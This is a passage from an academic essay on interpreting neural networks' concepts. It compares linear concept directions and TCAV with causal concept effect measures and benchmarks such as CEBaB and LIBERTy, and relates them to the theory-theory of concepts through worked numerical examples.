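With these rules, (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6), so a half plus a third is five-sixths. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that nothing in the pair makes the first number the numerator. A second programmer could put the denominator first. Her rule for addition would then have to be (a, b) + (c, d) = (ac, ad + bc), which gives (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (1, 5). For her, (1, 2) is two and (1, 3) is three, so she has correctly added them to get five. Both programmers use the same rule for multiplication, so someone who only saw them multiply couldn't tell what either one's pairs meant.

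This way of building one system's behaviour out of another's operations is called Church encoding, after the logician Alonzo Church. Conceptual role semantics is the more general idea that a symbol gets its meaning from what it does inside a system. Piantadosi and colleagues think many ordinary concepts work like this. For example, we understand "postage stamp" through its relations to letters, payment and delivery.

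In its strong form, the theory-theory makes a closely related claim, that a concept's role in a theory makes it the concept it is. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) draw this connection in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, using an example from Murphy and Medin. "Prime numbers or apples" seems incoherent as a category until we learn about Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm, and then it makes sense as a list of things to talk to her about. The category's members stay the same, but our knowledge of how they are related changes.

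Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we have to examine how a language model's internal states relate to one another to tell what it means by a word. We can't tell from its architecture, its training data or the task it was trained on. This counts against dismissing such models because they only predict the next word, and against assuming that a vector that responds to flu means what "flu" means to a doctor.

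They also explain why text might be enough to learn conceptual roles. People's concepts shape what they write, so a model that learns to predict the text might recover some relations between those concepts, much as astronomers can learn about gravity from the moon's movements. The argument is plausible, but it only shows that the evidence is in the text, not that a model uses it.

Piantadosi and colleagues discuss the theory-theory briefly. They say that whether a crowd is a parade might depend on how many people there are, why they are there and how they are walking. They then claim that language models may already have networks of terms that get their meaning from their relations to one another, which only tests on those models can settle. They also claim that vectors can encode the logical statements and graphs that psychologists use to write theories down, which anyone can check with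 pencil and paper.

### Putting "the virus causes the cough" into a vector

The technique comes from vector-symbolic architectures, which manipulate symbols by doing arithmetic on long vectors. The key operation is binding, which links two vectors, often by multiplying them entry by entry (written ⊙). In Piantadosi and colleagues' example, binding the vector for Virginia to the vector for George Washington records where he was born. Dividing the result by the Washington vector gives back the Virginia vector.

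Here is an invented version for flu. Take four vectors, each with 10,000 entries that are +1 or −1 at random. Two of them, *virus* and *cough*, stand for concepts. The other two, CAUSE and EFFECT, stand for roles. The theory that the virus causes the cough is then the vector

t = CAUSE ⊙ *virus* + EFFECT ⊙ *cough*

To ask what the effect is, multiply t by EFFECT. Since 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1, EFFECT ⊙ EFFECT is a vector of ones and drops out:

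EFFECT ⊙ t = *cough* + EFFECT ⊙ CAUSE ⊙ *virus*

The last term looks like random noise and resembles none of the four original vectors. To identify the answer, one takes the dot product of the result with each known concept's vector and divides by 10,000. This gives about 1 for *cough* and about 0 for *virus* or any unrelated concept.

Suppose an analyst doesn't know about the roles and looks for *cough* in t directly. The dot product of t and *cough* is a sum of 20,000 numbers that are +1 or −1 at random. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is √20,000 ≈ 141, or 0.014 after dividing by 10,000. The table gives this score for several directions.

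| Direction compared with t | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| *cough* | 0 | 0.014 |
| *virus* | 0 | 0.014 |
| CAUSE ⊙ *cough* | 0 | 0.014 |
| EFFECT ⊙ *cough* | 1 | 0.010 |
| CAUSE ⊙ *virus* | 1 | 0.010 |

A probe along *cough* would therefore suggest that t has nothing to do with coughing, although a probe along EFFECT ⊙ *cough* easily detects the cough. The third row shows that t also does not look like a theory in which the cough is the cause. Piantadosi and colleagues mention that binding a cause to the things it relates could be as simple as adding the vectors, but plain addition wouldn't be enough here, because *virus* + *cough* is the same vector whichever one causes the other.

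A defender of directions can rightly point out that EFFECT ⊙ *cough* is itself a direction, which a linear classifier could learn from examples in which coughing is an effect and examples in which it isn't. But EFFECT ⊙ *cough* and EFFECT ⊙ *fever* are nearly at right angles, just like any two unrelated vectors. An analyst who found directions for ten different effects would have a list of what the theory contains, but she would miss how it is organised. The directions would look unrelated to her, and nothing about them would suggest that multiplying each one by the same vector turns it into the concept it involves.

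### From one link to a causal graph

One vector can also hold several causal links, although the method has to change slightly. If we added smoking to t as another cause and wheezing as another effect, we couldn't tell which cause went with which effect. Piantadosi and colleagues mention a further operation that helps, which is to shuffle a vector's entries in a fixed order that can be undone. Write S(*cough*) for the shuffled version of *cough*, and let the shuffled vector in each pair be the effect. A graph in which the virus causes both symptoms and smoking also causes a cough is

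g = *virus* ⊙ S(*cough*) + *virus* ⊙ S(*fever*) + *smoking* ⊙ S(*cough*)

Multiplying g by *virus* and undoing the shuffle gives the effects of the virus, *cough* + *fever*, plus noise. Multiplying g by S(*cough*) gives the causes of a cough, *virus* + *smoking*, plus noise. Without the shuffle, *virus* ⊙ *cough* would be the same as *cough* ⊙ *virus*, so the arrows would have no direction.

The noise increases with the number of links. With 100 links in a vector of 10,000 entries, the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of about 0.1, while a right answer still scores about 1. With 1,000 links, the standard deviation is about 0.32, and roughly 6 per cent of wrong answers score above 0.5. A vector of this size could therefore hold what most people know about flu, but not everything a medical school teaches about it.

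Subtracting the two terms that contain S(*cough*) represents an intervention, a perfect cough suppressant, and leaves the link from virus to fever in place. But something has to do the subtracting. A network that stored g and never multiplied it by anything would have a causal graph that it couldn't use. As with the fractions, S marks an effect only if the rest of the system uses it that way, for example by predicting that removing the virus will stop the cough but that suppressing the cough will not remove the virus.

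### Surfaces instead of directions

A theory could also take the form of a shape in the vector space. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) matches theories of concepts to branches of mathematics. Prototype and exemplar theories need a space with distances, in which a concept is a cluster of nearby points. Many networks also represent words this way. Otsuka links the theory-theory to functions instead, and traces the idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze. Lotze described a concept as S = F(a, b, c), where F determines how the features constrain one another, rather than as a sum of features, S = a + b + c. For instance, an animal that flies usually has lungs and not gills.

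Such a constraint defines a surface. The equation x² + y² = 1 allows only the points on a circle, and a more complicated equation might allow only the combinations of features that a real face can have. Mathematicians call a smooth surface like this a manifold. Otsuka describes networks that learn to generate images and can gradually turn a face with glasses into one without by moving along what seems to be a manifold of faces.

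A single direction can easily miss a category defined by an equation. Suppose the category's members lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and everything else lies evenly around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. The two groups have the same average, so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. A network could still tell them apart by calculating x² + y². If one unit in a later layer held the result, a linear probe on that layer could separate the groups perfectly, but you couldn't work out the equation from the probe's direction.

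Otsuka presents functions as only one way to understand the "theory" in the theory-theory. This caution is justified because a manifold, like an ordinary equation, does not show what causes what. It can represent which flu symptoms occur together, and perhaps explain why Rehder's students gave low ratings to a shrimp whose features didn't fit together. To represent the direction of causation as well, a network needs something like the shuffle in g.

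Otsuka also distinguishes using a concept to describe data from using it to infer something new, and says the difference depends more on the modeller's purpose than on the mathematics. People often use similarity spaces for prediction, for example. So representing concepts in a vector space with distances does not by itself commit a modeller to the similarity view of concepts.

### Is the claim too easy?

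A computer's memory holds a long list of 0s and 1s, which is a vector, and that list can encode any causal graph that anyone has drawn. In that sense, vectors can clearly represent theories. Piantadosi and colleagues note that even a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules can carry out any computation, so the ability to represent theories is not unique to vectors.

Defenders of this view would argue that vectors also do the other things concepts do. Similar concepts can have nearby vectors, which would explain why people accept that a robin is a bird faster than that a goose is. A vector is also a list of numbers, which resembles the activity of a group of neurons. They picture a single vector for each concept, which a person converts in different ways for tasks such as judging similarity or giving a definition.

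The hope that vectors can represent theories is reasonable, but it is not yet clear how to combine binding with the right similarities between concepts. Binding works well when the vectors are random, but random vectors are all equally unlike one another, so *robin* would be no closer to *canary* than to *rose*. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report the criticism that binding gives the wrong similarities between complex ideas. For example, the vector for a virus as a cause, CAUSE ⊙ *virus*, should be similar to the vector for *virus*, but the two are at right angles. Converting the vectors differently for each task might solve both problems, though Piantadosi and colleagues leave the details to future work.

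They concede that no existing model has the full range of human conceptual abilities. They name causal reasoning among the weaknesses of language models, citing a study of GPT-3, which was already an old model when they wrote. They also leave open what evidence could distinguish vector-based models from the alternatives. This is a serious gap in a theory about the mind, because if vectors can encode anything, no experiment on shrimp or flu could count against the theory.

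Their more important concession for explaining networks is that they don't know how language models come to encode conceptual roles, "if they do at all". They cite evidence from 2019 that some recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, may learn a form of binding. But we wrote g by hand and knew which vector to multiply it by, and an analyst studying a trained network has neither advantage.

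### Whether a direction could be the concept

Suppose two hospitals use networks with identical early layers but different later layers. An analyst finds the same direction for flu in the early layers of both. When the input includes a note that an antiviral drug has stopped the virus, one network lowers its predicted probability that the patient will need a bed, and the other does not.

On the weak claim, that concepts are only parts of theories, both networks can have the same concept FLU, and the direction may well be that concept. The theory is in the rest of the network, mostly in the weights that determine what the network infers from flu. This fits Rips's proposal that a concept has a stable label and a separate store of knowledge. A defender of directions can accept this version of the theory-theory, as long as she doesn't claim that finding the label tells her what the network has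 learned about the disease.

The strong claim implies that the two networks have different concepts, because flu plays a different role in each. The direction is the same in both, so it can't be the whole concept in either. Retraining one of the later layers could change the concept without changing the direction.

Keil's idea that a concept is itself a small theory is easier to reconcile with vectors, because a vector like g could contain the whole causal graph. But a score along g would measure only how closely the activations match the graph overall, so it would barely change if the network's graph had an extra link from the virus to a headache. To find that link, the analyst would have to multiply the activations by *virus* and examine the result.

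Rogers and McClelland had said much the same about their own small network. Its representation units don't stand for anything in particular, so inspecting their activations doesn't reveal what the network has learned. To find out, a researcher has to give the network an input and look at its output. We would expect this under the Inferential Model of concepts.

TCAV tells us more about flu's role in the network than a simple probe does, because it measures how one output responds to a direction. That response is still a small part of the role, and a theorist who accepts the strong claim would want to know the rest, including what the network infers about the virus, the fever and the drug.

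She would also face the holism objection, because every round of training changes some of these relations. Piantadosi and Hill draw a comparison with the discovery that water is H₂O, which enriched people's concept of water though the word already had a meaning. This explains how a concept can be meaningful before anyone knows the whole theory, but not whether it is still the same concept afterwards. The weak claim is more practical for an analyst who wants to compare a network before and after retraining, because she can keep one direction fixed as the label for flu and examine how the network's use of it has changed.

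## The case for measuring the causal effect of a concept

An analyst who labels a direction "flu" needs to know that it represents flu and not something that usually accompanies it. If most of a hospital's notes about flu date from winter, a classifier trained on them may partly learn to detect the season. The TCAV score for "flu" would then partly measure the model's sensitivity to winter.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, illustrate this problem with pictures of streets. Suppose the presence of bicycles and the presence of cars have a correlation of 0.8, but a network has learned to recognise bicycles without using the cars. Editing out the cars would hardly change the network's score for "bicycle", but a method based on correlations could still report that cars explain the score. Been Kim, one of the paper's authors, had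 led the work on TCAV, which the paper names as a method with this weakness.

Goyal and colleagues propose to change the concept and see what happens to the output. Their measure, the causal concept effect (CaCE), is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

where f(X) is the network's output for an input X, C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and E stands for an average over inputs. They treat an image as the effect of many concepts, such as the objects in the street and the time of day, and the network's output as the effect of the image. The intervention changes a concept before the image exists. Anyone who has the network can calculate the last step exactly, so the difficulty lies in knowing what the image would have been.

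An average can hide a lot. If adding a car raised the score for half the pictures and lowered it equally for the rest, CaCE would be zero. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, therefore define an individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) for one actual input x:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Here c′ is the concept's new value, and u stands for the circumstances that led to x. For a patient's admission note, the effect is how much the network's output would have changed if the patient had not been coughing but everything else behind the note had been the same. It is a structural counterfactual whose outcome is the network's prediction.

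### Red bars and green bars

To compare CaCE with TCAV, Goyal and colleagues drew images of a single red or green bar and trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Because they had drawn the images, they could repaint any bar and measure the effect of colour exactly. When each colour was equally common in both classes, CaCE and TCAV both indicated that colour did not matter. They then made 90 per cent of the horizontal bars red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars green. Repainting a bar still did not change the network's answer, so the CaCE of colour remained zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

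To see how this could happen, suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for green and −1 for red, the second is 1 for vertical and −1 for horizontal, and the rest of the network uses only the second. In the biased data, the average activations are (1, 0.8) for green bars and (−1, −0.8) for red ones. The difference between these averages, scaled to length 1, gives (0.78, 0.62) as the direction for "green". A step in this direction raises the second unit's activation, and so raises the score for "vertical" in every image. The TCAV score is therefore 1, although colour has no effect on the network's output. A linear classifier might have avoided this mistake by using only the first unit, but if that unit were noisy, the classifier would give some weight to the second unit too.

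Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with other proportions. The third column of the table gives an estimate of CaCE that uses a generative model. The fourth gives the difference in average output between bars of the two colours, without any intervention.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True CaCE | Estimated CaCE | Difference in averages | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
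| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would have a difference in averages of 0.2, because 60 per cent of red bars and 40 per cent of green bars are horizontal. The other rows show that networks do sometimes rely on a correlated feature, since the network used colour when it almost perfectly predicted the answer.

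The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV because its scores ignore the size of each change, so a score of 0.96 could reflect a large effect or a tiny one. In the first row, the network may have been slightly sensitive to colour, with an effect small enough to round to zero. But a user who read 0.76 as a sign that colour mattered would have been misled.

### Producing the input that never existed

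Researchers cannot change the color of a patient's retina, or go back and admit a patient without her cough, so they have tried several ways to approximate the input that such a change would have produced.

Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Theirs also takes the value of the concept as an input, so it can rebuild the image with that value changed. The estimates in the table come from pairs of images that it generated from random numbers. When it started from actual images, the estimate in the last row was 0.30, about half the true effect. The autoencoder also learns from the same correlated pictures as the classifier, so it may add a car when someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks: the class itself should have a large effect, and a random dummy concept should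 have almost none. They warn that passing both checks doesn't prove an estimate right. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, object that the method needs either closely controllable data or a very accurate generative model, and that researchers may have neither in practice.

For text, people can write the missing version. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to change only the part of each about the food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint and leave a complaint about the waiter as it was. The resulting dataset, CEBaB, has 15,089 texts. Five other judgements of each text confirmed that 99 per cent of the edits had achieved their goal.

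With these pairs, we can measure an effect just by running the network twice. Abraham and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict a review's star rating. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. The same change to service raised BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars but people's ratings by only 0.98, which suggests that BERT gave too much weight to service. A direction for "good service" would not have revealed this, because a direction isn't measured in stars.

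Abraham and colleagues also used the pairs to test several explanation methods. As a baseline, they looked for a real review that already had the desired labels, such as good food with the same bad service, and compared the network's outputs for that review and the original. This simple matching beat almost every other method, including TCAV. However, the baseline used information about whether the food got better or worse. TCAV didn't have this information, so it could hardly predict whether the rating would rise or fall.

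In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model edit the texts. Their prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to leave alone, and may also mention mediators that the change could affect. On CEBaB, these edits explained the networks better than matching did. But matching can be up to 1,000 times faster, so they also trained a network to find good matches by placing each text close to its edited versions. Averaging over several edits or matches improved every method they tested.

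A fourth approach, concept erasure, changes the activations instead of the text. A method called LEACE removes everything that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The estimated effect is the difference between the network's outputs before and after the erasure. Like TCAV, this approach depends on the network representing the concept linearly. It can also only estimate the effect of removing a concept, and there is no obvious way to remove a concept such as a person's age.

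Gat and colleagues give a formal argument for preferring counterfactuals. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger CaCE, and they consider this property necessary for any faithful explanation. They show that if a method using only observed data ranks two concepts correctly, one can add a hidden common cause that leaves the data unchanged but reverses the order of the two effects on some network. The method will still give the original ranking, which is now wrong.

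They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. This half of the theorem has limited use because the proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals get the same prediction, on average, as a true intervention would. Whether a language model's edits meet that assumption depends on how well the model predicts what else the intervention would have changed.

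### How one CV can have two effects

Deciding what else would have changed can alter the size of an effect considerably. In this invented example, a network scores CVs with the formula

score = 0.5 × degree + 0.1 × group

where "degree" is 1 for applicants with a degree and "group" is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. In group A, 60 per cent have degrees. In group B, 40 per cent do.

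If we change the group on a CV from B to A and nothing else, the score rises by 0.1. But perhaps people in group A have more degrees because schools treat them better. Education is then a mediator, and some applicants from group B would have had a degree if they had belonged to group A. Letting the change reach education gives an average effect of

0.1 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2

The first figure is the direct effect and the second is the total effect. An auditor who wants to know whether the network treats otherwise identical applicants differently should look at the first. The second is more useful for finding out how much being in group B disadvantages people once the network starts scoring them. Goyal and colleagues define the intervention to hold the other concepts fixed, which gives 0.1, but later work under the same name often lets the mediators change.

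We cannot determine from the CVs whether the total effect is really 0.2. Suppose instead that parents pass on both their group and their advantages, and that group membership does not itself influence education. The two groups' average scores would still differ by 0.2, but the total effect would be 0.1, because changing someone's group would not change her education. Someone therefore has to decide whether the causal graph should include an arrow from group to degree.

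Estimating individual effects requires even more assumptions. Suppose everyone has an amount of luck, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Members of group A get a degree if their luck is below 0.6, and members of group B if it is below 0.4. If we moved everyone in group B to group A, the one in five whose luck is between 0.4 and 0.6 would gain a degree, and their scores would rise by 0.6. Everyone else's scores would rise by 0.1. The average rise is still 0.2, but nobody's score rises by that amount. A different equation for luck could produce the same average from different individual effects.

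### Benchmarks with a known causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, get around this uncertainty by writing the causal model themselves. They built three datasets, each from a structural causal model (SCM) with at least eight concepts:

- In the first, nurses talk to someone from human resources, and a network predicts whether they will experience physical violence at work, verbal violence or neither. The graph is a simplified version of one from a study of nurses in Minnesota.
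- In the second, applicants write personal statements and the network grades their quality. Gender affects the grade only through other concepts, such as education and work experience.
- In the third, patients describe their symptoms on a medical forum, and the network has to decide whether they have migraine, sinusitis or influenza.

The SCM generates a value for each concept from its causes and some random noise. The language model GPT-4o then writes a text that includes all these values. It also gets a template for the text's structure and a persona, with details such as hobbies, which make the texts more varied. To produce a structural counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep the noise, the template and the persona, change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They set GPT-4o's temperature to zero to remove randomness in its word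 choice, which they could not otherwise have held fixed.

In one of their examples, an African American man works as a psychiatric nurse. The equation for a nurse's department is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is 0 for African Americans, and the departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2) and emergency (3). A noise value of 0.8 would fit this nurse, because 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. If he had been a woman, the sum would have been 1.2, which rounds to 1. In the counterfactual interview, the nurse is indeed a woman in intensive care.

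This is absurd as a theory of nursing careers. Toker and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to be true, because they want to know what causes a network's output, not why nurses choose to work in intensive care. Their reply is good, within limits, because an explanation of a network can be faithful even if the network has learned something false.

The disease data are closer to the theory-theory, because the disease is the cause of all seven symptoms. Some symptoms also affect others. The equation for headache, for example, is

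headache = 0.7 × migraine + 0.4 × sinusitis + 0.3 × light sensitivity + 0.3 × congestion + noise

again with rounding, so that 0 means no headache, 1 a mild one and 2 a strong one. Influenza does not appear in the equation. It makes congestion more likely, so in this model flu causes headaches only by blocking people's noses. If a flu patient has strong congestion, no sensitivity to light and a noise value of 0.2, the sum is 0.8 and she has a mild headache. Without the congestion, the sum would be 0.2 and the headache would be gone too.

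### What LIBERTy found

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five networks. They trained three of the networks, DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5, on texts from each dataset, and gave the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. Five of the methods were forms of matching. The other three were edits by the language model Gemini-1.5-Pro, linear erasure with LEACE, and ConceptSHAP.

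The seven methods that explain individual predictions were scored on two measures. Error distance measures how far a method's estimated effect is from the effect given by the structural counterfactual, so a perfect method would score 0. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises the probability of a given answer more. A perfect method would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

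| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on the predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a model not trained for the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Language-model edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |
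| Linear erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the rest because Toker and colleagues ran linear erasure only on the disease data and only for the three networks they had trained. In that setting, the language-model edits had an average error distance of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, so they were only slightly better than erasure. Fine-tuned matching scored 0.29 and 0.79.

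Fine-tuned matching may also look better than it is. It measures the similarity of two texts with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same answer as the networks. When the network to be explained was also a DeBERTa model trained on the task, the error distance was 0.16. For GPT-4o it was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for matching on concept probabilities. The method works best when the model measuring similarity is nearly a copy of the network being explained. This makes it more useful to a hospital that trained its own network than to one that pays to use someone else's.

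ConceptSHAP, a method by Yeh and colleagues, ranks concepts by their importance to the network as a whole. It starts from a concept activation vector for each concept and measures how much adding that concept to a set of others improves the accuracy recoverable from the set. The concept's score is a weighted average of these improvements over all possible sets of other concepts. Toker and colleagues compared ConceptSHAP's rankings with those based on CaCE. Its order-faithfulness was 0.444 for workplace violence, 0.333 for diseases and 0.448 for CVs, while a random order would give about 0.5. For the same three networks, fine-tuned matching averaged 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85.

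This is the most direct evidence here against using concept activation vectors to rank concepts by their effects. But ConceptSHAP was built to measure how much of a network's accuracy the concepts account for. A concept can predict the output well because it occurs alongside what the network uses. Its high completeness score may then be correct, and the mistake is to treat that score as a measure of the concept's effect.

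### Why the edits did better on restaurant reviews

Language-model edits were the best method on CEBaB but did worse than every form of matching on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to how the correct answers were produced. In CEBaB, people made small changes to short reviews, and a language model is good at making the same sort of changes. In LIBERTy, a change spreads through equations that the editing model has no access to. Gemini might be able to predict that gender can affect a nurse's department, but it could not predict that this nurse would have ended up in intensive care. Matching has an advantage because it draws its comparisons from texts that the same equations produced.

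If this explanation is right, telling the editor more about the causal graph should help. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CV data, and it helped a little. A prompt that named only the change had an error distance of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, while one that also named the mediators and confounders had 0.57 and 0.54. They describe the second as the best of the four, but in their results a prompt called "Fix All" did better, with 0.54 and 0.58. It isn't entirely clear what that prompt shows, because they describe it as telling the model to keep every other concept fixed, whereas the printed version lists all the concepts and allows adjustments to those that are causally linked. Fine-tuned matching had 0.28 and 0.79 for the same networks and data, so even the best prompt left most of the gap between prompting and matching.

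Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o rewrites each LIBERTy text from scratch. In one published pair of CVs, the only concept that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium. But the second CV also says that she has led teams and increased client engagement, which the first doesn't mention. A network might well grade her higher for that. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the data, so by their definition the extra achievements are part of the effect of her background. An editor who changed one sentence and left her achievements alone would get a different effect, and that wouldn't seem to be a mistake.

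Toker and colleagues had 13 people check the texts. They could find or infer 94 per cent of the concept values overall, but only 85 per cent of those in the CVs. They also found the counterfactuals plausible, rating them 4.4 out of 5 on average. So the texts are good imitations, though nobody has shown that the methods would rank in the same order on texts that people wrote. The models used, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Gemini-1.5-Pro, also all date from 2024. A newer model might be better at working out the consequences of a change, but it still could not determine the noise values behind a particular text.

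The benchmark also measures how sensitive each network is to each concept, which is useful even to someone who doesn't care about explanation methods. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the answers. For CVs, changing an applicant's race moved GPT-4o's probabilities by 0.417 in total, compared with a true effect of 0.636 in the SCM, and changing gender moved them by 0.208, compared with 0.369. They suggest that GPT-4o's effects are smaller because companies train such models to pay less attention to demographic concepts. That may be true for hiring, but in the workplace violence data GPT-4o's figure for race was 0.724, higher than any other network's and well above the true effect of 0.484.

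### An effect on the output is not yet a theory

A defender of directions could adopt most of this argument, because she wants to know what changes a network's output, and CaCE measures that in units her users understand. It also lets her check her directions. If coughs have a TCAV score of 0.9 but deleting the cough from admission notes barely changes the predictions, either the direction represents something other than coughs or the network's sensitivity to it is too small to matter. She can measure the effect of deleting the cough without the network's activations, which she needs to calculate the TCAV score.

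The CaCE is less useful to a theory-theorist. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili point out that a single score for a concept isn't enough to answer simple questions, such as whether a network ever predicts flu without a fever or always predicts it with one. Suppose half of all patients have a cough, independently of whether they have a fever. One network predicts flu only when a patient has both symptoms, and another whenever she has either. Adding a fever changes the first network's prediction from 0 to 1 for the half of patients who cough, and the second's for the half who don't. The CaCE of fever is therefore 0.5 for both networks, although a fever is necessary but not sufficient for the first to predict flu, and sufficient but not necessary for the second. If a third network predicted flu for patients with exactly one of the symptoms, the CaCE of fever would be zero.

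Individual effects would reveal these differences, because an analyst could look separately at patients with and without a cough. But these effects would still describe only how symptoms affect a prediction, while the theory-theory is about how the disease, the infection and the symptoms are related. Explanations that contain a causal graph try to include some of those relations.

In the structural causal model that Toker and colleagues wrote for LIBERTy's disease data, influenza causes fever, whereas a network predicts influenza from fever. Giving a patient a fever can therefore change the network's prediction to influenza, but it cannot give her influenza. A network that had learned only which symptoms go with which diagnosis could have the same causal concept effects as one that had also learned that influenza causes fever.

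## Can a direction or a set of examples capture a category held together by causes?

We can use the causal-model theory of categories to calculate what a direction leaves out. In the earlier example, inflamed airways usually make a flu patient cough, so she is more likely to have neither feature than to have either one alone. People tend to rank combinations of features this way when they judge what to expect of a category member, so a direction that captured the whole of FLU should be able to reproduce that ranking.

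### Why adding up features gives the wrong order

The following argument applies a limit on single-layer networks that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in 1969. The argument does not come from a published paper, but it uses only arithmetic.

Suppose one unit in a layer is 1 if the patient has inflamed airways (I) and 0 if not, and another unit does the same for a cough (C). Any direction in this layer gives patients a score of the form

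score = β + w₁I + w₂C

| Flu patient | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.63 | β + w₁ + w₂ |
| Neither | 0.20 | β |
| Inflammation only | 0.12 | β + w₁ |
| Cough only | 0.05 | β + w₂ |

The weight w₂ has to be positive for "both" to score higher than "inflammation only", but negative for "neither" to score higher than "cough only". It can't be positive and negative at once, so no direction in this layer puts the four patients in the right order. Turning the score into a probability with a rising curve would not help, because that leaves the order unchanged.

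The causal link creates the problem, because without it the logarithms of the four probabilities are exact weighted sums of the features. With the link, if a cough is more likely than not in patients with inflamed airways and less likely than not in other patients, w₂ would have to be both positive and negative. We would expect this pattern of likelihoods for any symptom with one main cause. No weighted sum can match the ratings Rehder's students gave either, because when feature 1 caused the others, adding it raised the rating of a shrimp that had the other three but lowered the rating of a shrimp that had none of them.

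But the argument does not apply to detecting flu. A hospital's probe learns to tell flu notes from other notes, so it needs the probability that a patient has flu given her features. In the earlier example, that probability was highest for patients with both features, followed by inflammation only, a cough only and neither. The score 2I + C gives the same order. A direction can therefore detect flu well without being able to measure how well a patient's features fit together as a case of flu.

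A defender of directions also has a good answer to the original problem. Suppose the layer has a third unit, B, which is 1 only if the patient has both features. An ordinary unit can compute this as the larger of 0 and I + C − 1. Then

score = 0.20 − 0.08I − 0.15C + 0.66B

gives all four probabilities exactly, and (−0.08, −0.15, 0.66) is a single direction. So whether a direction can represent the category depends on what the network has already computed by the time it reaches that layer.

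Language models seem to compute combinations of this kind. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) uses a text about Bob, who "rode a desert animal in Egypt". To tell that the animal is a camel and not a lizard, the model has to combine "desert" and "animal" with the riding. In Llama, the direction for Bob's text was almost at right angles to the one for "desert" (cosine −0.04), and both worked on held-out objects. In Gemma, the two directions were only partly distinct. This shows that a combination can have its own direction, though a model could learn that people ride camels from how often the words occur together.

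A theory-theorist can reply that the direction only reads off the result of a computation done before it, as it did with unit B in the earlier example of the two circles. Otsuka gives the example of the category HEALTHY FOOD. Kale, lentils and whole grains don't look much alike, but a function that maps each food to its calories, fibre and protein puts them all in one simple region. The knowledge of nutrition is in the function, so someone who saw only the region would miss it.

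The network also has to compute the right combinations, so Murphy and Medin's question about what directs attention to the useful ones comes up again. The answer may be training, but then the explanation of the category should include what the earlier layers learned.

Some methods avoid the limit by not representing concepts as directions. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) mentions one that learns concept activation regions, whose boundaries can curve. A curved boundary could separate patients whose features match from those whose features don't, even without unit B. The completeness score that Yeh and colleagues recommend would not reveal the problem, because it allows any classifier to use the concept scores. Inflammation and cough could therefore be a complete pair of concepts even if no weighted sum of them gives the answer.

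### The same hundred patients under three causal stories

Example sets avoid the first problem, because a set of notes can contain any mixture of features. A hundred notes about flu patients might include 63 with both features, 12 with inflammation only, 5 with a cough only and 20 with neither. We can get all four probabilities by counting the notes, but not the direction of causation, as the following calculation shows. Neither this calculation nor the argument about weighted sums comes from a published paper.

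If inflammation causes the cough, then giving all 100 patients a perfect cough suppressant would still leave 75 with inflamed airways. The reverse model from earlier, in which coughing causes the inflammation, fits the same notes. But in that model, suppressing every cough would leave only the inflammation from background causes, in 37 or 38 patients. A third possibility is that something hidden causes both features and neither affects the other.

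| Per 100 flu patients | Inflammation causes cough | Cough causes inflammation | Hidden cause of both |
|---|---|---|---|
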